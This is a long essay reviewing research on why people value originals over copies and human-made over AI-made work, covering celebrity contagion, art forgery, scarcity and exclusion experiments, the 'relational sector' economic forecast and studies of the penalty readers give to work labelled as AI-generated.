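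In the first experiment in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin and colleagues, each participant named someone they considered very moral, very immoral or a mixture. Some had to name a celebrity and others a person they knew. They then rated how much they would like to own that person's sweater, watch and gloves. Good character and fame both raised the ratings. The desire for physical contact varied mainly with character, and expected market demand mainly with fame. But one of the two questions about contact asked whether participants would like to hug the person or shake their hand. People generally want to hug those they like, so the answers don't separate contagion from affection very well.

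In the second experiment, 455 people named a celebrity they admired or despised and rated how willing they would be to buy that person's sweater on eBay. They rated their willingness again after learning one more fact about the sweater. People became more willing to buy an admired celebrity's sweater when they learned it was one of the celebrity's favourites, and less willing when they learned the celebrity had never opened the box. For despised celebrities, contact had the opposite effect. Learning that demand was high made people more willing to buy in both cases, so some were presumably thinking about resale.

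This experiment can't show whether people want the sweater's history itself or something they imagine the wearer left behind, because a sweater that stayed in its box also has a different history from one the celebrity wore every weekend. Washing a sweater that John F. Kennedy wore can show which they want, because it doesn't change the fact that he wore it.

Newman and Bloom (2014), in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, asked people to bid on a celebrity's sweater that either would or would not be sterilised first. People bid substantially less for a sterilised sweater if they liked the celebrity, and more if they disliked them. Possible damage to the wool doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have lowered bids in both cases.

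This is a problem for the final reading. Someone who valued the sweater for its own sake, because of its connection with Kennedy, would have no reason to pay less after the wash, so the drop in price reflects something that washing removes. If bidders believe that a trace of Kennedy is really in the wool, they are treating the sweater's history as evidence of a hidden property. That fits the evidential reading, though the belief is doubtful. If they don't believe this but would enjoy wearing the unwashed sweater more, the experiential reading fits. A fan who wants an actual hair from the collar is a simpler case, since the two sweaters then differ physically. People would still pay something for the clean sweater, and the final reading could explain some of that, as could the prospect of resale.

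Newman and Bloom also looked at real auctions, where more physical contact with the owner predicted higher final bids for the belongings of well-liked people such as Kennedy, and lower ones for those of Bernard Madoff, the financier convicted of fraud. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*, the Madoff effect was slight, and contact made no difference for items that sold for more than $10,000. Bidders at that level may be thinking like investors. These sales involved real money, which is a strength, but objects that people touch a lot also differ in kind from those they don't.

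Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 experiments when they planned one with 1,200 participants. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before anyone collects data, accepted their plan in May 2025 (Chambers, 2025, *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*). One reviewer had advised against running the study on the seemingly backwards grounds that the theory wasn't established enough to be worth replicating.

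### A perfect copy of a child's toy

A child attached to a blanket is unlikely to be thinking about its resale value, as an adult might. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, offered to copy the belongings of three- to six-year-olds with a scientific-looking machine that seemed to duplicate any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet with an accomplice behind it, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. A quarter of the children refused to let it copy the toy or blanket they slept with, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. The children were more willing to accept a copy of an ordinary toy.

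If the children had simply distrusted the machine, they should have worried about both toys. But a child who suspects that copies come out slightly wrong would mind a bad copy of the bedtime toy more, so this comparison doesn't quite rule out the evidential reading. The comparative reading doesn't explain the preference well, because nobody else wants the blanket.

In another experiment, six-year-olds heard that a goblet was special either because it was made of precious metal or because it had once belonged to the Queen. They thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth the same as the original, but often valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy. This result is easier to interpret, because the children evidently trusted the machine to copy silver, but seem to have thought it couldn't copy ownership by the Queen.

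### Number 1 of three million

Even remote contact with a person can affect people's preferences. Smith, Newman and Dhar (2016), in *Closer to the Creator*, found that people prefer number 3 of a limited edition of 100 to an otherwise identical number 97. They attribute this to a belief that early copies are closer in time to the creator.

In an article for general readers, Dhar, Newman and Smith describe sales of the Beatles' *White Album*, whose first edition ran to about three million numbered copies. Number 23 sold for $13,750 in 2012, and number 1 for $35,000 a year later. Across nearly 8,000 eBay sales, buyers paid more even for copies numbered around 850,000 than for those around 950,000. An owner might boast about having number 1, but it is hard to imagine anyone boasting about number 850,000, so the comparative reading probably explains only the premium for the lowest numbers.

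Dhar and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the serial numbers didn't follow the order of production. People preferred the item made earlier to the one with the lower number. When the numbers were associated with a company instead of a person, they had no effect on value. People who approved of Barack Obama valued low numbers on Shepard Fairey's 2008 poster of him more than people who didn't. These last two results are hard to explain evidentially, for example by early copies being crisper, since a company's early copies should be crisper too.

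The Beatles didn't press the records and Obama didn't print the posters, so "contagion" seems to have become a name for any felt connection with a person. It may be a mistake to look for one mechanism behind all of it. For instance, if an early pressing feels connected to the band because of when it was made, washing it shouldn't change its value much. The broader sense is the one that matters for text, because a text file carries no physical trace of its writer. A reader can still feel closer to a friend through the first draft of the friend's text than through the fortieth forwarded copy.

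### Moon rocks

People also care about the history of things that no person made. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact copies of any object. Each person considered one object and its copy, and estimated what each was worth, how much they would like to own it and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the answers into a score out of 100.

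| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Sweater owned by Kennedy | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans valued the copied sweater 50 points less than the original. Indians valued it only 11 points less, a difference small enough to be chance, but the two groups treated the moon rock almost identically. Indian participants might not have cared about Kennedy in particular, so Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the study with 609 people and a sweater belonging to each participant's favourite living celebrity. This time Indian participants valued the original sweater more than the copy, but the gap was still larger among Americans. The researchers think that more individualist cultures put more value on objects connected with individual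 people. They consider weaker belief in contagion an unlikely explanation, because there is evidence that beliefs about contamination are, if anything, stronger in India.

Data from two countries are enough to show that the size of the preference varies with the population, but not to establish a theory about individualism. If a reward model averaged American and Indian raters, its discount for the copied sweater would fit neither group.

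The moon rock is also hard to explain with any theory based on people, because it contains no one's essence. A geologist could even learn as much from a perfect copy as from the original, provided they knew what it was a copy of. Participants in both countries apparently wanted the rock that had actually come from the moon.

### What is wrong with a perfect forgery?

In 1937 a painting called *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer, and experts admired it. It turned out to be a forgery by Han van Meegeren, and its value collapsed although the paint hadn't changed. Philosophers have disagreed about whether the admirers had good reason to change their minds.

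Alfred Lessing, in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), thought they had no aesthetic reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The aesthetic qualities of a painting are qualities that people can perceive by looking at it.
2. Learning that a painting is a forgery changes nothing that people can perceive by looking at it.
3. So a forgery is exactly as good, aesthetically, as it would be if it were genuine.

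Lessing didn't think forgery was harmless. Van Meegeren's picture lacked originality, because Vermeer had already worked out how to paint that way in the seventeenth century. But originality depends on a painting's place in the history of art, so nobody can see it by looking at one canvas. The philosopher Gregory Currie defends something close to the first premise. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* quotes him as saying that two paintings differ in an aesthetically relevant way "if and only if there actually is a perceptible difference between them".

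Nelson Goodman attacked the second premise in *Languages of Art* (1968). He asked readers to imagine a Rembrandt and a copy that they can't currently tell apart. Knowing that one is a copy gives them reason to think they may learn to see a difference. It also changes how they should look now, since looking at the two is practice for telling them apart. Van Meegeren's case supports him. People found his pictures much easier to distinguish from Vermeers once they knew which were his and could study them as a group.

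Goodman's reply works only if there could be a difference to find. That is a reasonable assumption about oil paintings, but it fails for the machine-made duplicates in Gjersoe and colleagues' study and for the two birthday poems. No amount of practice will help a reader tell two identical texts apart. Goodman accepted this about literature, and held that any correctly spelled copy of a poem is as genuine an instance of it as the manuscript. So his argument gives no reason to prefer the friend's text to the same text from a language model.

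In *Artistic Crimes* (1979), Denis Dutton replied that every work of art is the result of a performance, in which someone solved problems with the means available. Appreciating the work includes judging what that person achieved, which depends on who did what, and when. A forgery misrepresents this, whatever it looks like, so people misjudge something they were right to care about. Dutton's example was a dazzlingly fast piano recording. A listener who discovers that an engineer sped up the tape will feel cheated, and hearing the same notes again won't change that. A language model's poem that passes as a friend's misleads its reader in the same way. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated art, likewise emphasises the viewer's ability to reconstruct human effort.

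Dutton and Lessing both think that van Meegeren achieved less than Vermeer, and they disagree only about whether that makes the painting worse as an object of aesthetic appreciation. The experiments can't settle that, but they show which facts people respond to. Dutton's theory fits the two paintings of the covered bridge well, since an independent painter achieved something that a copyist didn't. *What's wrong with an art fake?* found that people rated identical pictures lower, including on the artist's talent, when the label called them copies, which also fits his theory. Lessing could answer that it was sensible to rate the artists' talent lower but snobbish to rate the pictures themselves lower.

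But Dutton's theory doesn't explain the washed sweaters, because Kennedy didn't achieve anything by wearing one. Currie, who spoke alongside Newman at a seminar in Leeds, found contagion too illogical to explain the value of originals, according to a-n. He suggested that people value the traces of the artist's making and thinking that are evident in the work. That would be a sensible reason to want the original brushstrokes, but a perfect copy would show the same traces.

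### A landscape put back

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) extends the argument about forgery to natural landscapes. In his example, a mining company wants to dig up some coastal dunes and promises to restore them so well that nobody could tell. Elliot argued that even a perfect restoration wouldn't fully make up for the destruction, because people value wild places partly for how they came about, through natural processes continuous with a distant past. The restored dunes would have a different origin, so they would lack part of the original's value, much as a forgery does. He granted that restoring damaged land is better than leaving it damaged, and he didn't think that everything natural is good.

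Lessing's argument applies easily here, since the restored dunes are just as beautiful, but it doesn't refute Elliot's conclusion, because Elliot thought more than beauty was at stake. Goodman's argument could apply to any real restoration, because an ecologist who knew the site's history might learn to spot planted grasses, but Elliot stipulates that there is no detectable difference.

Dutton's account gives the strangest result. If people valued origins only as achievements, they should prefer the restored dunes to the originals, because rebuilding dunes grain by grain would be a great feat of engineering and the wind achieved nothing by piling them up. Most people presumably wouldn't, and the participants who prized real moon rocks weren't admiring anyone's achievement either. The final reading explains both cases if a thing's value can depend on its relations to other things, which a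 later section discusses.

Elliot's argument is weaker if people are objecting to the mining company rather than to the artificial dunes. To set the company aside, suppose a storm washes the dunes away and volunteers rebuild them perfectly. Nobody has done anything wrong, so any remaining sense of loss isn't resentment. Now suppose the wind happens to rebuild them instead, with every grain where it was. These dunes are natural, but they aren't the old ones. Someone who thinks the wind's version is as good as the original, but the volunteers' version is slightly worse, cares about natural origin. Someone who mourns in both cases was attached to those particular dunes, as a child is to a blanket. Elliot's argument depends on the first attitude, or at least on a concern for an unbroken natural history, but people who sympathise with it may often have the second.

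### Who got paid

Elliot also imagined owning a delicate carving and then discovering that someone had been killed so that the carver could use the bone. Nearly everyone would stop enjoying the carving, and few would call that reaction a mistake about its shape. People would be objecting to the carving's moral history rather than to its maker's identity or skill.

Image generators raise a milder version of this problem, since developers train them on artists' work, often without asking them. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, found that 45.7% of the distinct prompts in a large collection named an artist. To test whether buyers care about paying those artists, they showed 168 people pairs of AI-generated wall pictures that varied in price, material and how the artist was compensated, and asked which they would be most likely to buy, if either.

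Using an artist's style raised what people would pay by $4.67 on average, though the estimates for individuals ranged from about −$10 to $20. Compared with no compensation, people valued a royalty on each sale most, and they also valued a guarantee that the AI had used no artist's style. The estimated value of a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate question, 87% agreed that artists should receive fair compensation when an AI uses their style. Nobody bought anything in the survey, so respondents could favor artists without spending money.

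None of the compensation arrangements changed the picture on the screen, so the evidential reading explains little here. Wang and colleagues suggest an experiential explanation, that buyers want to enjoy the style without feeling guilty. The difference between the royalty and the flat fee suggests another. The developer has already paid the flat fee, so it is part of the picture's history, whereas the royalty is paid only because the buyer buys. People who valued only the royalty might not care about that history and might just want their money to reach the artist. But they also valued avoiding artists' styles altogether, which suggests that history does matter to them, since that guarantee pays nobody. With so few participants the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner study would offer two finished pictures, with a set amount already paid to the artist of only one.

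Wang and colleagues also trained a model much like a reward model. They had workers choose the image they liked more in 5,000 of 50,000 pairs, each with one image whose prompt named an artist and one whose prompt didn't. Then they trained a vision model to predict these choices from the pixels. Across all 50,000 pairs, it predicted a small preference, of about 1.8 percentage points, for the images that borrowed an artist's style. Training an image generator on those scores would tend to make it imitate artists more often, and the scores would be the same whether or not the artists had been paid.

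## Scarcity: how many exist and who goes without

A collector might want copy number 23 of the *White Album* because few low-numbered copies exist, because they seldom come up for sale, or because other collectors want one and won't get it. People call all three scarcity, but rarity, unavailability and exclusion don't always occur together. A toddler's finger painting is rare, since only one exists, but nobody outside the family would want it. A bestselling novel isn't rare, but it is unavailable to a library reader who has to wait two months for it. Exclusion requires a second person who wants the thing and can't have it.

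The distinction matters for the birthday poem. If the friend had sent the same verses to sixty people with the names changed, the person turning forty would probably be disappointed. Nobody else was hoping to receive the poem, so the disappointment has nothing to do with exclusion. More likely, the person would mind that the friend gave each recipient less thought, and the number of copies matters only as evidence of that difference in effort and provenance.

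### Two cookies or ten

Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, recruited 146 women at the University of North Carolina for what they described as a consumer survey. Each student tasted a chocolate chip cookie from a jar that held either two or ten, and said how much she would like to eat more. In some sessions, a second experimenter came in before the tasting and swapped the jar for one with more or fewer cookies. He said either that he had taken the wrong jar by accident or that his own participants were eating more, or fewer, than he expected.

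The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (would very much like more) to 9 (not at all), so lower numbers mean a stronger wish for another cookie.

| What happened to the jar | Two cookies at the end | Ten cookies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Swap because of an accident | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Swap because of other students' appetites | 2.6 | 7.0 |

Students wanted the cookies more when the jar held only two, and most when other students had eaten the rest. Cookies from a jar that had just gone from two to ten appealed to them less than cookies from a jar that had held ten all along. The reason for the increase made no clear difference.

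None of this affected how good the students thought the cookies tasted. Worchel and colleagues suggest that students inferred that a popular cookie must be good, but then the taste ratings should have risen too, although students who had just eaten a cookie may not have needed its popularity to judge the taste. The ratings also count against the experiential reading, since a cookie from a nearly empty jar apparently tasted like any other.

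The comparative reading explains the results only slightly better. The experimenters told some students that many participants were still to come and others that few were, but this didn't change how much the students wanted the cookies. Worchel and colleagues explain part of the result by reactance, the tendency to want something more when one is losing the freedom to have it. Reactance is a response to unavailability and can occur without rivals, so it doesn't obviously explain why losing cookies because other students ate them had more effect than losing them by accident.

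Later experiments mostly concern shopping. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (2022), a meta-analysis by Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, pooled 416 effect sizes from 131 studies of what people say they intend to buy. It found that scarcity from high demand works best for utilitarian products, limited supply for experiences, and time limits for purchases that buyers are highly involved in. Ladeira, Lim and colleagues report in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity* that people are more likely to buy when demand is excessive than when supply is restricted. Oruc's dissertation, which pooled research from 1968 to 2014, found that scarcity raises willingness to pay and makes products seem more exclusive and more popular.

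A shopper who hears that a toaster has nearly sold out learns something about the toaster, because other people have chosen to buy it. If their purchases are good evidence that a product works, this explains why demand matters so much for useful things.

### What other people can't have

Imas and Madarász, who mostly excluded people at random so that a shortage wouldn't suggest quality, were testing a model of what they call superiority-seeking. In its simplest version there are two people, i and j, and one object. Let v_i be what i would get from the object itself, and v_j what j would get from it. If i has the object and j goes without, its value to i is:

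v_i + α · max(v_j − v_i, 0)

The second part is α times the amount by which j wants the object more than i does, or zero if j wants it less. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much i enjoys j's unmet desire. If α is 0, i values the object without regard to what anyone else wants, as a consumer does in ordinary economics.

Suppose i values the object at v_i = 4, j values it at v_j = 10, and α is 0.5. If j can't have the object, it is worth 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7 to i. If j also gets one, j's desire is no longer unmet and the object is worth 4 to i. It is also worth 4 to i if j goes without but values it at only 3. Rarity therefore adds nothing by itself, and a one-off that nobody else wants has no premium. Because the object is the same in every case, a score given to a single item can't represent this preference, as a later section explains.

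The model also predicts less trade. Without superiority-seeking, i and j could trade at any price between 4 and 10 and share a gain of 6. With α at 0.5, i won't accept less than 7, so the gain falls to 3, and a transaction cost of 4 would prevent the sale. As α approaches 1, i's lowest acceptable price approaches 10, the most j would pay. Imas and Madarász offer this as one explanation of the endowment effect, the finding that owners ask more for their things than buyers will pay.

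Other implications are stranger. Someone selling one of their two Swiss watches should prefer a buyer who already has a watch to one who has none, even at the same price. A diamond should be worth more to its owner than an imitation that onlookers couldn't distinguish from it, because other people want diamonds and can't afford them. If j got a free copy of i's object, j would gain 10 and i would lose 3. Whether that loss should count is an ethical question for later.

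With more than two people, the basic model counts only the largest gap between i's desire and the desire of someone who goes without. One desperate person therefore adds as much to i's enjoyment as a thousand equally desperate people. Imas and Madarász call this assumption somewhat extreme and also present a version that accounts for the average gap.

### Four experiments

High prices also leave people without things, but usually not in a way that tests this model. If everyone has the same budget and a shop sells a product to anyone who will pay $20, the people who go without it want it less than the buyers do. An ordinary auction likewise sells the object to whoever wants it most. The model predicts no boost in either case. Excluding people at random is different because some of them will want the product more than those who can still buy it.

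The first experiment, with the custom T-shirt, had 118 participants in groups of four, six or eight. The experimenter rolled a die in front of them to decide who could not buy a shirt. Imas and Madarász report that bids from the remaining participants rose by nearly 50%, while Imas writes in the 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that willingness to pay "roughly doubled". The median bid rose from $2.50 to $5, so the two figures may be different summaries of the same bids.

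Even though the draw was visibly random, participants might have felt lucky to be included, or taken the exclusion of others to mean that the experimenter was short of shirts.

The second experiment dealt with the supply problem by auctioning one shirt to each group, with the highest bidder paying their own bid. The average bid was $1.41, and excluding people at random raised bids by 78 cents, even though economists normally expect bidders to offer less when they have fewer competitors. When two people out of six were excluded, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more than a full group of six did.

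In another version of the auction, everyone first rated how much they wanted the shirt. The experimenter then excluded those with the lowest ratings and told the group so. The remaining bidders generally bid less than those left after a random draw, and about as much as groups with no exclusion. Ordinary theory predicts that they would bid more than those left after a random draw, because they were keener on the shirt. The model predicts the lower bids if α is large enough, because the winner hasn't beaten anyone who wanted the shirt more. This evidence is less consistent than the evidence for random exclusion in general, since the difference between the two methods was statistically clear only when the experimenter excluded two people, not one or three.

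The third experiment gives the best evidence against the idea that exclusion works as a sign of quality. Imas and Madarász moved it online, where the 446 participants were anonymous, and used a print of a painting by one of the authors. Each participant was grouped with three others and stated the most they would pay for the print in three situations, in which one, two or all three of the others would face a coin flip that might bar them from buying. Participants stated all three prices before anyone flipped a coin, so they couldn't have been responding to a feeling of luck.

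Some participants heard that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. They offered $3.67 on average with one coin, 32 cents more with two and 68 cents more with three. Other participants heard that the rest of their group wanted the print no more than they did, and additional coins made no significant difference to their offers.

Hearing about other people's enthusiasm raised offers for the print by only 34 cents when there was one coin, which was not statistically significant, and offers then rose with each additional coin. Someone who took the enthusiasm as a sign of quality should have offered more on hearing about it, and the number of coins should have made no further difference, because it has no bearing on the print's quality once the enthusiasm is known.

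Of the people who heard that the others were keen, 51% offered more for three coins than for one, 29% offered the same and 20% offered less. But 26% of those who heard that the others were less keen also offered more as the number of coins increased, which the model doesn't predict. So some of the 51% would presumably have raised their offers anyway, and perhaps a quarter of participants were responding to the others' unmet desire. The 20% who offered less may have disliked the thought of someone missing out, or may just have answered carelessly.

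The last experiment concerned a monopoly. Suppose two customers value a product at 4 and a third values it at 10. A seller who knew this could charge each customer that amount and collect 18. If the seller instead turned away the third customer, the product's value to each of the others would rise to 4 + 6α. Together they would pay 14 if α is 0.5, which is less than selling to all three would earn, but 18.8 if α is 0.9. Imas and Madarász estimated an α of about 0.9 from the T-shirt experiment, though they caution against putting much weight on the estimate.

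Real sellers don't know what each customer would pay. Imas and Madarász prove that in their basic model such a seller can still earn more by excluding some customers at random, provided there are enough customers. Excluding one person loses the seller one expected sale but makes every remaining customer a little more likely to buy, so in a large enough crowd the gain exceeds the loss. The proof assumes that one disappointed person can raise the product's value for everyone else, which is harder to believe of a million strangers than of eight people in a room.

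To test the idea, they asked 100 people what they would pay for the art print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median rose from $4 to $6. (Imas writes that it nearly doubled, which is closer to the result for the 53% of participants who would pay more under exclusion. Their median rose from $5 to $9.) A seller would have earned more by turning 40 people away, as long as each print cost at least $2 to supply. At lower costs, the lost sales outweighed the higher price. Copying a text or image file costs almost nothing, so this experiment gives sellers of such files no reason to turn away that many customers.

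Participants in the monopoly experiment saw both situations side by side, which may have encouraged them to give two different answers. The earlier print experiment had the same weakness, but it also had a check that the monopoly experiment lacked, a group of people who heard that others were less keen.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Imas and Madarász cite research in which credit card customers became more interested in a more expensive card after people with lower incomes could get the one they already had. They suggest that the original card had lost some of its superiority boost. But people also use cards to signal wealth to others, and a card does this less well when more people can get it. Such signalling can't explain the results with the online prints, because nobody else would see the participants buy them.

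Wanting to exclude others may not be part of a generally unpleasant character. In a follow-up with 150 people, Imas and Madarász found that it didn't correlate with altruism or cooperation. It did correlate weakly (0.16) with anti-social punishment, which in experiments of this type generally means paying to punish people who had contributed to a shared fund.

### One print or many

Graelin Mandel and Imas have since tested whether exclusivity adds as much value to AI-made work as it does to human-made work. According to Imas's essay, people bid on physical art prints with different descriptions of how much AI had been involved. On average, they valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-made print 21% more.

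Imas explains the difference by saying that people see AI work as inherently reproducible, whatever they are told about the number of copies. If bidders believed what they were told, exact duplicates can't be their whole worry, because a printer can copy a human-made picture just as easily. They may have been thinking of near-copies, since anyone can type a similar prompt into an image generator and get thousands of similar pictures, far more than a painter could make.

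Imas gave a somewhat different account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He described a comparison between one copy and 500, and said the number made no difference to the price of the AI print. This conflicts with the 21% increase in his essay, unless that increase was too small to distinguish from chance. In both accounts, exclusivity added more to the price of the human-made print.

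He also told Patel that the price of the human-made print falls when there are 500 because buyers no longer feel connected to the artist. This wish for connection resembles the preference for low serial numbers that Smith, Newman and Dhar found. It differs from wanting something that others can't have, since a buyer could feel it without competing with anyone. The experiment varied rarity without barring anyone at random, so it can't separate a wish for connection from a wish to exclude. Some bidders may also have thought that a one-off would be easier to resell.

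Researchers could tell bidders that the company deleted the image generator after making the print. If the premium for the only copy of an AI print over one of many then rose from 21% to 44%, reproducibility would be the likely explanation. If it stayed at 21%, the lack of a human artist would be a better explanation.

### The relational sector

Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, has based a forecast partly on these results. He expects that as AI makes most products cheap, spending and jobs will move into what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and craft.

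Imas starts with farming. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, although Americans eat no less. Food became cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest. He therefore asks what people will want more of as AI makes them richer.

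The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas thinks exclusivity will strengthen this pattern, because it is harder to have enough of an advantage over other people, who keep getting richer too, than to have enough food. He also mentions Starbucks, which decided that it had automated too much and began hiring more baristas per store.

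Imas forecasts only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, and he accepts that workers' share of national income could fall. He is more worried about poorer countries whose economies depend on producing commodities for rich ones.

The exclusion experiments support only part of this forecast. They help explain why people might pay more for a painting or a bespoke suit, but exclusivity isn't why most patients want a human nurse. If people keep paying for human nurses after machines can do the same work, it will be for another reason. Imas told Patel that people have an intrinsic preference for empathy and connection, but that economists lack the data to say how strong it is. He would like researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service if a person did one part of it, such as delivering a diagnosis, and machines did the rest.

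A premium for exclusivity can't survive if everyone becomes rich enough to pay it, because a handmade suit that everyone can afford excludes nobody. To preserve the premium, sellers would have to keep some people out or keep inventing new things that some people can't have.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubts that human services will take up a growing share of spending. He asked Patel to imagine an economist in Mongolia centuries ago predicting what people would buy once machines did most of the work. The economist might reason that people can use only so many horses, yurts and bowls of yogurt, so they would end up spending nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented a huge range of other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible. Trammell expects AI to speed up this kind of invention.

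In a reply beneath Imas's essay, Trammell also objects to using today's rich as a guide to everyone's future. An American who earns $40,000 has perhaps the same income as someone forty times richer than average in medieval England. But nobody could predict the American's spending by studying that person's household, which would have had musicians and servants and could not have bought a car.

Imas replies that machine-made shirts and chairs displaced handmade ones while most households were poor and had to buy whatever was cheaper. He thinks people may go back to paying for the human element once basic goods cost very little. That is possible, but the Mongolian economist could have made the same argument about singers. Trammell also allows that human services could take a larger share, if people tire of machine-made goods so quickly that the value of an extra one falls faster than the quantity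 grows.

Patel raised a different problem. People who earn money by serving each other will spend some of it on machine-made goods, but machines don't need people to serve them. Money would leave the human part of the economy more easily than it came back, so that part's share of the whole might shrink even if every customer preferred a human barista.

In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Collier fears that the forecast is right. She looks at three groups whose members didn't get their standing from work: courtiers at Versailles, upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in the West End of Boston in the 1950s. All three were hard for outsiders to enter and put great effort into watching for people who broke the rules. The duc de Saint-Simon went to court over heraldic emblems, and West End boys who did too well at school could expect merciless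 bullying.

Collier grants that many of these people enjoyed their lives, and that courtiers inherited centuries of feudal custom that a future society wouldn't. Three or four cases chosen for an essay also can't establish a general rule. None of them was a society where people made a living by selling human attention to strangers, as Imas's therapists and baristas would. A barista's job depends on serving anyone who can pay for a coffee, so that part of the relational sector might turn out much more open than Versailles. Exclusive prints and members' clubs are closer to what Collier describes.

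## How people judge the same work when told an AI made it

A forecast that people will keep paying for human work depends on how much they care that a human did it. Researchers can measure this by showing everyone the same work and randomly labelling it as human-made or AI-made. If judgments differ between the two labels by more than chance would explain, the labels must be the cause.

In a typical experiment, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023, *Humans versus AI*) showed 149 people 30 paintings from Artbreeder, a website that generates images by machine learning. They labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created" at random, separately for each person, so about half the participants were told that a given painting was human art and the rest that it was AI art. Participants rated how much they liked each painting, how beautiful and how profound it was, and how much money it was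 worth. They gave higher ratings on all four scales to paintings labelled "human-created".

An AI had made every painting, so about half the labels were false. Bellaiche and colleagues chose this design because hand-picked human and AI paintings might differ in quality, which would make it impossible to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the painting. The result shows how much people's beliefs about who made a painting affect their judgment of it, but not whether they would prefer real human paintings to real AI ones.

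*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived the work (6 studies) and on their emotions and liking (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning they found in it (26 studies). This order makes sense because viewers can see how bright a picture is whatever the label says, but may well think it means less if nobody intended it to mean anything.

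The results also varied widely between studies. Art style, image source, setting and age explained some of the variation, but much of it remained unexplained. De Rooij concluded that the bias is probably not a structural feature of how people experience art. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor of how a label will change people's judgment of a particular picture.

### Trying to remove the penalty

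*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on writing. It covers sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants in total, according to *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). In most of the experiments, people read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT. Some were told that ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model" had written it, and others that a poet or a participant in an earlier study had.

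Labeling creative writing as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a poem rated 5 out of 7 when readers thought a person wrote it would drop to about 4.7. An effect that small can go undetected in a single experiment. In one experiment, the label reduced enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity.

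Raj and colleagues spent most of the project trying to make the penalty go away.

| What they changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person writing | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose, with a happy, sad or neutral tone | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Instructions to judge artistry, or to judge objective quality and coherence | No change |
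| An article beforehand about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No change |
| A name, a gender and a picture for the AI | Larger in one experiment, no change in the repeats |
| A person who used AI, instead of AI alone | About the same penalty |
| Prize-winning human stories, instead of ChatGPT's writing | The penalty remained |

With this many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so the failed repeats matter more than the occasional success. The experiment with prize-winning stories used five winners of a *Writer's Digest* competition from 2018 to 2022. Its 1,572 participants found the stories less appealing when told that an AI had written them, so the weakness of ChatGPT's writing in 2023 can't be the only explanation.

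In the same experiment, describing a story as the work of a person using AI lowered its rating about as much as describing it as the work of AI alone (0.390 points against 0.393). In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire found that people judged work by a human and an AI about as favourably as work by two humans, but thought less of the human who had worked with the AI and believed that person had put in less effort. The two results may be compatible, because McGuire's comparison was with a pair of people, who also have to share the credit, while Raj and colleagues' was with one person writing alone.

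The penalty extends beyond creative writing. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) tested rephrased text, summaries of news articles and persuasive writing. In a blind comparison, raters couldn't tell which texts came from a person. With labels, they favoured the "Human Generated" text by a preference score of more than 30%. They did the same when the researchers swapped the labels, favouring the AI's text because they thought a person had written it.

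Newman and Bloom's work on sculptures and furniture suggested that history matters less for useful things, and a news summary is about as useful as text gets. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that this rule doesn't carry over neatly from chairs to text, at least when readers see the two labels. (Haverals and Martin have compared people with AI judges on a similar task, which a later section discusses.)

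### Ratings and money

People can give a story a low rating without giving anything up. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) also asked people to make a sacrifice for a story. In December 2024 they had 654 Americans read the start of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had.

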